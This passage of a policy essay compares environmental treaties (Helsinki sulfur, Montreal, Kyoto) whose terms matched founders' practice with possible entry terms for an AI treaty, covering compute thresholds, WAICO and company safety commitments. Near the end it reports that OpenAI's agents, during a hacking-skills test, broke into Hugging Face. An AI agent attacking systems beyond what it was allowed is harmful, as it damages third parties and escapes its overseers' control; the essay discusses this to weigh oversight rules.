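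Belarus gives some idea of what happens when the Council keeps a state out. The Assembly suspended Belarus's special guest status in January 1997, after President Alexander Lukashenko had taken control of parliament, and the Council has never admitted it. Belarus went on executing prisoners, and its citizens could not bring cases against their government at the European Court of Human Rights. Lukashenko might have done the same as a member, and the Council was rejecting a government that had already abandoned reform, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in executions between the two countries to membership.

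## Environmental treaties whose terms matched what founders already did

The Council of Europe had a demanding standard and admitted states that fell short of it. Several environmental treaties instead began with a standard that most founders already met or were about to meet. Such a treaty requires substantial change only from states that join later, or from members if they tighten the terms.

Each delegation wants foreign competitors to bear the costs that its own laws already impose on domestic industry, whether for cutting smokestack emissions or testing AI systems. A government that doubts it can meet a target will not sign, so the terms tend to settle near what most founders already do, even though negotiators rarely intend to write an empty rule. The choice of base year can hide this, because a 30 percent cut sounds severe even if emissions have already fallen by 30 percent since that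 year.

A researcher can estimate how much a treaty required of a founder beyond its existing course by extending the founder's earlier trend to the deadline and comparing the result with the treaty's limit. Suppose a state emitted 100 units in 1980 and 90 in 1985, when it signed a promise to emit no more than 70 by 1993. If its emissions had kept falling by two units a year, they would have reached 74 by 1993 without the treaty. Only about 4 units of the required 30-unit cut from the 1980 level therefore went beyond the existing trend.

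Wettestad (1996), in *Acid Lessons?*, points out that recession, higher energy prices or a switch to nuclear power can cut pollution without any environmental policy. States may also start cutting pollution because they expect a treaty, and projecting that trend forward as the no-treaty baseline then hides the treaty's effect.

### Sulfur: the 30 percent club

Sulfur dioxide from burning coal and oil can travel hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain, often in another country. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on the problem, but it set no targets. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 set the first ones. It required members to cut their sulfur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, to at least 30 percent below 1980 levels by 1993.

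The founders of the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) practically admitted that they had written down their existing plans. The preamble notes that a number of governments "have decided to implement" emissions cuts of at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993, and Article 2 makes the same figure, deadline and base year an obligation. Ten governments, known as the 30 percent club, had made this pledge in Ottawa in March 1984.

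The table shows the test results for five members and three non-members. The figures are rounded from what governments reported under the convention, and later revisions change some by a few points.

| Country | Helsinki member | Change, 1980 to 1985 | Still to cut in 1985, in points of the 1980 level | Change, 1980 to 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | -55% | 0 | -65% |
| Austria | Yes | -50% | 0 | -80% |
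| Sweden | Yes | -50% | 0 | -80% |
| Hungary | Yes | -15% | 15 | -50% |
| Bulgaria | Yes | +15% | 45 | -30% |
| Britain | No | -25% | 5 | -35% |
| Ireland | No | -35% | 0 | -30% |
| Poland | No | +5% | 35 | -35% |

France, Austria and Sweden had already exceeded the treaty's target by the year they signed. France did so largely by replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones, under a program it had begun after the 1973 oil crisis. Bulgaria had the furthest to go to reach the target and met it, but so did Poland, which never joined. Heavy industry collapsed in both countries when communism ended.

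Every member met the target. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the 21 members together cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, and eleven of them cut theirs by at least 60 percent. The portal credits the Protocol with these cuts, but the non-members in the table also cut their emissions by around 30 percent, which is a reason for caution about that claim.

Britain refused to join the Protocol but eventually met its target, so the Protocol screened for willingness to promise the cut. Asked in Parliament whether Britain would join, the minister William Waldegrave said the government aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by the end of the 1990s but would not pay for the investment needed to guarantee it by 1993 (Hansard 1985). He also complained that the Protocol ignored cuts made before 1980, which a base year of 1970 would have counted. By his figures, a 30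 percent cut from 1980 would amount to 47 percent from the 1970 peak, so Britain had already cut emissions by about a quarter during the 1970s.

### Did Helsinki change anything?

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied sulfur emissions in 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, accounting for the fact that states chose whether to join the 1985 Helsinki Protocol. They found that states that ratified the Protocol had cut emissions significantly, but that the Protocol itself had no discernible effect. Earlier studies that credited the Protocol with cuts had not accounted for this self-selection.

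Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) challenged this finding in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, which followed 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and allowed each its own underlying rate of change. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol lowered emissions by about 3 percent a year. To test whether this could be chance, they simulated a thousand placebo protocols with randomly chosen members. The estimate stood out from the placebos under some methods of choosing members but not others, so they judged that no definitive conclusion was possible.

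Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, found a much larger effect. For each member she built a synthetic control, a weighted average of non-members' emissions that had tracked the member's own during the 1970s. Members' emissions were 23 percent below their synthetic controls after five years and 22 percent below after ten. No single country's result was statistically significant, but the average was. Isaksen thinks earlier studies missed the effect mainly because they gave each country its own time trend, which can absorb the change a treaty produces.

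The estimated effect depends on the start date. Isaksen measures it from 1980, just after the convention, to capture anticipatory compliance. Measured from 1987, when the Protocol took effect, the estimate is small and insignificant. The whole gap between members and their counterparts had therefore opened by 1985, the year governments signed. Isaksen reads this as anticipation, but acknowledges in a footnote that states whose emissions were already falling may instead have been more inclined to ratify.

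The early cuts look more like the reason for the Protocol than its result. Governments could not have cut emissions in 1980 or 1981 to score well against a 1980 base year that nobody had yet agreed on. The Protocol traces that base year to the first session of the convention's governing body, and the convention took effect only in March 1983. The convention itself does not easily explain the difference either, because Britain, Iceland and the United States had also joined it, and they are three of the four countries that appear most often in Isaksen's synthetic controls. Her estimate held when she changed the comparison group, so the Protocol's members probably did cut more than similar outsiders, but it is much harder to attribute the early cuts to a protocol that did not yet exist.

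### CFCs: a freeze, then a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use at the 1986 level from 1989 and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already banned most CFC sprays in the 1970s.

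Murdoch and Sandler argued in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997) that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were what each country would have made on its own. They used a standard model in which each country decides how much to spend on a shared benefit, taking the others' spending as given. If all countries have the same tastes, every contributor keeps the same amount for itself and contributes the rest. When that amount is 8, countries with incomes of 10, 14 and 20 contribute 2, 6 and 12, so contributions rise in a straight line with income. After controlling for differences in taste, Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly straight line between national income and CFC cuts. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, called the cuts "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior".

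CFC cuts that rose roughly linearly with income are weak evidence that the treaty matched what its founders already did. Rich countries used more CFCs, so a treaty that made everyone cut by the same percentage would have produced much the same pattern.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, also showed that the compilers of the emission data had estimated most of the figures because they lacked reports. The figures overstated the reductions compared with what countries reported to the UN. If a compiler fills a gap using a country's income, the estimated cuts will correlate with income whatever the country did. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had these figures and were responding to them. This is a fair defense of the data as a record of what governments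 believed about one another, but it does less to show how far each had cut its own emissions, which the straight line is supposed to measure.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the path CFC emissions would have taken if countries had acted separately with the path if they had acted together, and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did have an effect.

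The trend before the treaty also supports the skeptics less for CFCs than for sulfur. World production of the main CFCs had dipped after the spray-can bans but was rising again by the mid-1980s, so a promise to halve it went against the trend. But in 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. Either event could have brought cuts without a treaty. The early record can't show whether the treaty caused the cuts, and Murdoch and Sandler's argument covers only that record.

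The later terms are difficult to describe as existing practice. In London in 1990 the members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete ban by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the original targets, and eventually agreed to stop by 2010.

The Protocol also gave outsiders reasons to join. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs followed. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, stayed out at first but joined in 1992. In the ten-state model, these restrictions raise *B*. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied the decision to ratify and rejected free riding as an explanation, as one would expect if staying out was penalized.

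The members lowered the cost of compliance for poorer states instead. India and China used few CFCs per person in 1987, expected to use many more, and did not sign. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their use of CFCs was growing when they joined, so the treaty required them to reverse a trend, and both later phased CFCs out. This is the clearest evidence that a treaty whose early terms were fairly easy to meet later constrained its members, though cheaper substitutes also helped.

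There was at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. The scientists' monitoring network was older than the Protocol, and they would have detected the rise anyway, but without the Protocol China would have had no commitment to be held to.

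### Kyoto: entry that paid

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped each industrial country's greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, usually at a few percent below their 1990 level. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990. By the time of the negotiations, the collapse of Soviet industry had cut Russia's emissions by roughly a third and Ukraine's by about half.

A ceiling so far above actual emissions requires no cuts, and it can also let emissions rise elsewhere. Countries could sell any allowance they did not use, so Russia and Ukraine received a large asset, which critics called hot air. In 2009 Ukraine sold Japan the right to emit 30 million tonnes. A buyer could then emit more at home even though nobody had cut emissions in exchange.

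Russia gained more from joining the Kyoto Protocol than a lenient emissions ceiling. The treaty needed ratifications from states responsible for 55 percent of the industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and after the United States abandoned it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia could therefore set terms for joining, which founders usually do. Later that year the other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. The European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry to the WTO in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. The states that left had demanding ceilings. The United States never ratified its 7 percent cut, and Canada, which had promised a 6 percent cut, withdrew in 2011 with emissions well above the 1990 level.

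*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final accounts that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, although nine emitted more than their ceilings and covered the excess by buying units from abroad. Together the 36 beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and the paper attributes about 2.2 billion of that to hot air.

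Studies disagree about the effect on states with real targets. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. To deal with self-selection, they used membership in the International Criminal Court to predict which states would accept a Kyoto target, assuming that a general willingness to join treaties leads to both and that the court has no bearing on emissions. They found that a target lowered a country's own emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making the goods it imports. Their data end before the ceilings took effect in 2008, so the 7 percent reduction was anticipatory compliance, and it moved some of the pollution abroad.

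Joining the court may be a worse predictor than it looks. The European Union's members joined it almost as a bloc, and they also adopted climate laws of their own, including one that created a carbon market, which opened in 2005. Those laws were partly meant to carry out Kyoto, though some might have passed without it.

Almer and Winkler (2017) used synthetic controls, the method Isaksen applied to sulfur, and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the emissions of the major emitters with binding targets. This is only weak evidence against Aichele and Felbermayr's estimate of a 7 percent reduction, because a country-by-country comparison could easily miss an effect that small. Isaksen's estimated reduction in sulfur emissions averaged about 18 percent, and even that was too small to be significant in any one country. The evidence is compatible with a small effect on domestic emissions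 and gives little support for a large one.

### When it is worth writing down what states already do

One benefit of such treaties, as with the NPT, is that they can restrain states whose interests later change. Ireland had met the Helsinki target by 1985 without signing. It then opened a large coal-fired power station at Moneypoint, and by 1990 its emissions were only about 20 percent below the 1980 level. Had Ireland signed, the government might have fitted cleaner equipment, or signing might have made no difference, since the deadline was still three years away. Bulgaria barely stayed within the limit. A later review of the convention, summarized in edie's *EUROPE*, put its emissions 30 percent below the 1980 level, when those of Austria, Finland and Sweden had fallen by more than 80 percent.

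Lenient terms also make it easier to start measuring emissions. The Helsinki Protocol required every member to report its sulfur emissions each year, and a joint monitoring program calculated how much crossed each border. A government that already meets the limit has little reason to object to such reporting. When stricter limits were later proposed, negotiators already had the data to calculate them.

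The sulfur members did go further. In 1985 they promised to study whether deeper cuts were necessary, and in 1994 they signed the Oslo Protocol, which set a ceiling for each country based on the damage its emissions did and the cost of reducing them. Down To Earth's *Ban on brimstone* (1994) reported cuts ranging from 30 percent for Canada to 87 percent for Germany. Britain and Ireland, which had refused the uniform 30 percent, signed. But some of the new terms were again close to existing practice. Austria, Finland and Sweden promised cuts of 80 percent by 2000 and had roughly achieved them by 1993. Finus and Tjøtta (2003), whose work Isaksen reviews, simulated what countries would have done in their own interest and found that the Oslo targets were very close to it.

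Whether a treaty with easy initial terms later becomes stricter seems to depend on what those terms gave the founders. Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies that had developed substitutes stood to gain from a full ban on CFCs. Under Kyoto, countries with surplus allowances stood to lose from any tightening. When governments agreed on a second round of targets in 2012, they added a rule to cancel new surpluses of this kind. Russia had already declined a second target, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan protested against the rule. Founders who give states an asset to get them to join create a group with a reason to oppose stricter terms later.

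Writing existing practice into a treaty does the least good when the founders have already adjusted and a uniform standard leaves the adjustment to everyone else. In 1985 Poland would have had to cut sulfur emissions by 35 percentage points to join a treaty that required no further cuts from France. States that joined after 1990 could take until 1995, but the two extra years were not much help to a country that relied on coal, and they gave Britain no credit for its cuts in the 1970s. Separate ceilings met Britain's objection, and the ozone fund met India's and China's, but only after the founders had stopped treating their own starting point as the natural one.

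## AI entry terms that cost most states nothing

The 30 percent sulfur cut cost France nothing, but it would have cost Poland a good deal, because Poland, like nearly every European country, burned coal. Hardly any country, by contrast, trains frontier AI models. If an AI agency admitted only states that banned training above a set amount of computing, or required a license for it, almost every government could join without affecting any company on its territory.

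Laws usually set such thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's and New York's laws on frontier developers use 10²⁶.

### Two states, or perhaps a dozen

When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it looked hardest at the developers it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. All are American except ByteDance, which is Chinese. The list omits Anthropic, which is American, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but including them adds no new country. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data up to August 2026, also attributes nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

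The largest data centers are even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the top three in November as New Carlisle in Indiana (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 in Memphis (946) and Abilene in Texas (824). The five largest sites under construction or expansion are also all in the United States. About one in five of Epoch's estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Epoch could also have missed large sites in China. In August, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites, all in North America, Europe and Asia.

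On a strict count, there are two frontier states, the United States and China. American companies have trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest Chinese developers are probably close enough that a ban would stop them. Three other countries are harder to classify. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters, but the company's owner is American. France has Mistral, which has probably trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP but not 10²⁶. The United Arab Emirates funds its own models and is building a large campus that OpenAI will use.

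Whether the Emirates would count as a host depends on how the treaty defines the term. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the country where its main developer is based. Under that rule, the United States would be responsible for a training run by an American company in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates would be responsible if the treaty instead assigned each run to the country where the chips are located.

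An entry term at 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 1 percent of the United Nations' 193 members to change their behavior. Even if a lower threshold and a broad definition of hosting raised the number to a dozen, the other 181 would have nothing to change except their laws. The non-proliferation treaty had more room to change behavior, since roughly one in eight of its non-nuclear members had at least explored building a bomb.

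### What governments have signed so far

The AI declarations of the past three years show how readily governments sign texts that require nothing of them. The first four in the table come from a series of international AI summits. The others are Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and energy, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded.

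| Text | States | Frontier state absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | United States |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | None |
| Pax Silica declaration, by June 2026 | 24 | China |
| WAICO agreement, by November 2026 | 38 | United States |

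None of the six limits what a company may train. Smaller bodies have produced similar texts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reported that all the organization's members signed, including Djibouti, Cyprus and Rwanda. In November 2026 the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, which include the United States and China, adopted an AI text at Shenzhen. APEC works through voluntary undertakings, although KP.RU's *Страны АТЭС подписали договор о развитии ИИ-технологий на благо людей*, a Russian tabloid report, calls the text a treaty with common rules.

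The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement even though it would not have obliged them to do anything, so the burden of compliance can't explain their refusal. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, and the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security. A year later the same American administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Whether a government signs a text that requires nothing of it seems to depend on what it thinks of the wording, the host and the other signatories.

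The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it could bind its members. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the text in May of that year, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in September, on the first day it was open for signature. China did not take part in drafting it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and signing came well before ratification. The European Commission did not propose that the EU conclude the convention until June 2025 (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

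The convention covers AI used by public authorities, but each member may choose to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address their risks through other measures. Members need not apply it to national security work, and it sets no computing threshold. A state with frontier AI developers could therefore ratify it without those developers changing their practices.

### WAICO admits any state

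China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The agreement commits the organization to the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's functions. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* had counted Vietnam among the Southeast Asian states that stayed out, so Vietnam's government changed its mind within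 two weeks.

China's foreign ministry gave the total as 38 in November and said China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese business news report *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (第一财经, 2026). Russia accepted the agreement later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian accounting site Клерк.ру, gives November 26 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree accepting it, so it's unclear when the organization legally came into being.

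WAICO requires only that its members be sovereign states. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion article, says that WAICO had no budget mechanism or binding standards at its founding. Members therefore give up very little. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that Brazil joined while its government was advancing an AI bill modeled on European law. Kenya joined while hosting a data center project by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and Kazakhstan signed both WAICO's agreement and the Pax Silica declaration.

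No G7 or EU country has joined Waico, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. China is thus the only frontier state among the 38 that have joined, and the terms don't restrict its developers. In mid-November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### What other states can contribute

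States without frontier developers can still affect what those developers do, most directly by refusing to host them. Suppose the United States and China both required licenses, and a company that failed to get one looked for another country. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most developers trained on in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run. At the lower speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 chips. The chips and their servers would draw about 40 megawatts, and the chips alone would cost nearly $900 million at $30,000 each.

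Dozens of countries could supply 40 megawatts, so possible hosts far outnumber frontier states at this threshold. Today's leading runs need more power than that, and engineers are harder to move than chips. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

If twenty countries would make good hosts for an AI developer avoiding the treaty's rules and nineteen join, the developer goes to the twentieth. The first nineteen promises not to host it might raise its costs or slow it down, but most of the benefit comes when the last country joins. An agency that wants to deny developers a refuge should therefore care less about how many states join than about whether the few with spare power, capital and access to chips do. Those states would also give up investment by joining.

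Governments can also report which chips and data centers they have. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of Epoch AI's notes, estimates that Epoch's database covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents out of 20.2 million sold. Epoch finds sites through satellite images and building permits, and generally includes only those planned to reach about 100 megawatts. It could miss a 40-megawatt cluster that the local utility, customs service and tax office would all know something about. Most governments would have little to report at first. Their reports would matter more as smaller clusters became able to do the same work as large ones, if someone checked the reports.

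Many chips also pass through third countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have used Southeast Asia to get around this. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips or ship them through its ports. Neither country trains frontier models, but a treaty that tracked chips would work badly without them. Of the two, only Malaysia is in WAICO.

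The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not frontier states by the strict count, but they make machines, chips and materials that every large cluster depends on. All four belong to Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains rather than limit training. A training license requirement would not burden them, but a rule on chip exports could cost their leading companies a lot of money.

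Broad membership can also make the rules easier to defend. A 2024 United Nations report, cited by Daily Sabah, found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. If those initiatives' members wrote a training limit, they could look like a cartel protecting its lead. Opinion among uninvolved states can sometimes sway a powerful one, as it seems to have done when China signed the nuclear test ban. But China never ratified the ban, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it had about sixty signatories.

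Finally, a government can promise restraint before it has anything to restrain, as most members of the non-proliferation treaty did. With AI, this opportunity may not last long. An Epoch projection reproduced by Longterm Wiki shows the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP rising from 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, and some will probably come from countries that have no developer of such models now. A parliament can pass a licensing law more easily while no domestic company is lobbying against it, and a later government that wanted to drop the law would have to repeal it openly.

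### Voting on other people's costs

If an agency had WAICO's present membership and gave each state one vote, the 37 members without frontier developers could outvote China, the only member that has them. They could pass a strict training limit without giving up anything themselves, and China could then comply, ignore the limit or leave. Expecting this, the United States would have little reason to join.

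The majority could just as well be too lenient. States that train no frontier models still want cheap access to them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries. A frontier state could offer that access in exchange for votes against a limit on its own developers. States that give up nothing under a rule have little reason to insist on it when offered something better.

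Founders can give frontier states more weight in the agency's decisions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by reserving board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. They could also require frontier states' consent to any training limit, which would keep the majority from exploiting those states but let them block every limit. The supermajority rule that Downs and his colleagues studied helps only while committed states make up more than a third of the members, and in an agency open to all, their share would fall below that early.

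The other risk is that people judge the agency's effect by its number of members. An agency with 180 members and no frontier state might cover 5 percent of the world's frontier training, while one with two members might cover 95 percent. Founders could require members to account for a set share of training compute before the treaty takes effect, as Kyoto did with emissions. But the United States could then demand concessions for joining, as Russia did with Kyoto, and probably from the first day.

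### Is the promise really free?

Poorer states can object that a training limit takes away an option they might later want. In *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, a sympathetic account of WAICO, Xiong (2026) writes that developing countries' first question is how to get the means to build and govern any AI system at all, and that rules for frontier systems they don't yet build come later. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, China's president, Xi Jinping, said the world should avoid creating "new historical injustice" in AI. India refused to join the non-proliferation treaty on similar grounds, because it let five states keep weapons that all other members had to renounce.

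The earlier model of entry can include this cost. Suppose compliance costs a state nothing today, but there is a 5 percent chance that one of its companies will want to train above the threshold within twenty years, and stopping it would then cost 40. The expected loss is 2, so if membership is worth only 1 after the cost of proving compliance, a government that looks twenty years ahead should refuse. A government that expects to leave office in three years may sign anyway, so its signature is weak evidence that its successors will accept the cost.

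One reply is that most of what developing countries want from AI does not need frontier training. China's action plan, published alongside WAICO's founding, lists science, manufacturing, healthcare, education, agriculture and public administration. A clinic or a drought forecaster can use or adapt an existing model, but the state then depends on whoever made it. Xiong reports Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, warning that closed platforms tie countries to a single supplier, and according to Daily Sabah, models that anyone may download also create dependence. Guaranteed access to models from several suppliers would answer much of this objection. WAICO's main offer so far is smaller, at 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

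Founders could also let the limit expire or rise unless members renew it. A fixed limit restricts more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $400 million now will cost $100 million in five years, and the limit will affect many ordinary companies instead of a handful of giant ones. But if the danger comes from the amount of computing itself, the same run will be as dangerous in 2031 as in 2026, and raising the limit to be fair to latecomers would defeat its purpose. How much founders can concede here depends on how closely danger is tied to computing power, which nobody has settled.

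The objection is also stronger against licenses than against bans. A ban removes the same option for all companies, including American and Chinese ones, while licenses may go mostly to the companies that already lead. A license that developers from any country could get by passing the same tests would be fairer in principle, but newcomers would still find the tests expensive.

Most governments are unlikely ever to train models above the limit, so a modest benefit should outweigh giving up that option. India, Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could more realistically do so, and theirs are the promises an agency would most want. A training limit is therefore easiest to accept for the states whose behavior it would change least.

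### Sorting the terms

The table sorts some possible entry terms by what they would cost a state without frontier developers.

| Entry term | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse principles for safe AI | Nothing | No conduct attached |
| Stop current training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | No run to stop |
| Report data centers above 20 megawatts | Something now | Staff, a register and inspections |
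| License re-exports of AI chips | Something now | Customs work and lost transit trade |
| Refuse sites to unlicensed developers | Something now | Lost investment, for states that could attract it |
| Ban future training above a fixed threshold | Something later | The threshold becomes affordable |
| The same ban, renewed every five years | Something later, probably less | Members can revise it |

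The terms that cost something now are mostly administrative, and richer members could pay for them. Without help, many governments would probably fall behind on reporting, as about half the early members of the Montreal Protocol did. Staff for a chip register would be cheap next to a $900 million cluster. A state that earns money from chip transit or hopes to host a foreign developer would want more than staff. The agency would have to offer it something outsiders can't get, such as access to chips or models.

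## AI entry standards taken from the founders' existing practice

Founders could also write entry terms that require only what the leading developers already do, so that even the frontier states would not have to change their practice. Governments wrote the 1985 sulfur protocol in much the same way. Founders of an AI treaty could draw on the many safety rules that companies and legislatures have published since 2023. But these rules differ in strictness, and companies keep revising theirs, so the treaty's effect would depend on which rules the founders copied and when.

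### The texts a negotiator could copy

The broadest text is a set of commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and which risks it considers intolerable. If it could not keep risks below the intolerable level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had joined by the following February.

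Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* records that the governments behind the Seoul ministerial statement only hoped to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit of early 2025. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies, none of them Chinese, that had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, calls such frameworks a foundation for the laws that followed in California, New York and Europe.

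California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must write, publish and follow a framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not require an outside audit. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

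The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives makers of general-purpose AI models a way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties have applied to them since that August. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires risk assessments, incident reports and, with some exceptions, testing by outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Meta declined to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

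The newest text is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor, and has a board committee oversee the rest. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that the companies are to have the internal team and the auditor by December 31, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

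### Six possible terms

The table lists six terms that founders might take from these texts and compares each with what developers did in 2026. The last column is the least certain because it is a judgment about events that did not happen.

| Entry term | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers | Would it have altered a decision in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Already do it; California requires it | Mostly do not, though some promised to | Not in the United States |
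| Incident reporting | Required, for a narrow class of incidents | Report cybersecurity incidents to their government | Perhaps, with a broader definition |
| Outside audit | Promised by December 31 | No public sign of independent audits | Possibly, if auditors had started before July |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun | No public sign | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Pause when safeguards are missing | Promised at Seoul; Anthropic's own policy is now conditional | Promised by the Seoul signatories | Yes, Anthropic's change of policy in February |
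| Limits on internal deployment | Anthropic announced one in November | No public sign | Probably the likeliest to have prevented an accident |

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work within a company with roughly an employee's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company has begun working with them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged in September to match this.

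Internal deployment means a company's own use of a model, often long before public release. It matters because in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A rule about public release would not have covered that test, but a limit on what unreleased models may do inside the company, or an evaluator watching the test, might have caught the problem.

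Incident reporting would probably have done less. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the episode, the company found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so any deadline that began with OpenAI's discovery would have started after the attack was public. California's definition is also narrow. It counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, so a treaty that copied it might not have required a report at all. The European code comes closer to covering the episode, with a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model.

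### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

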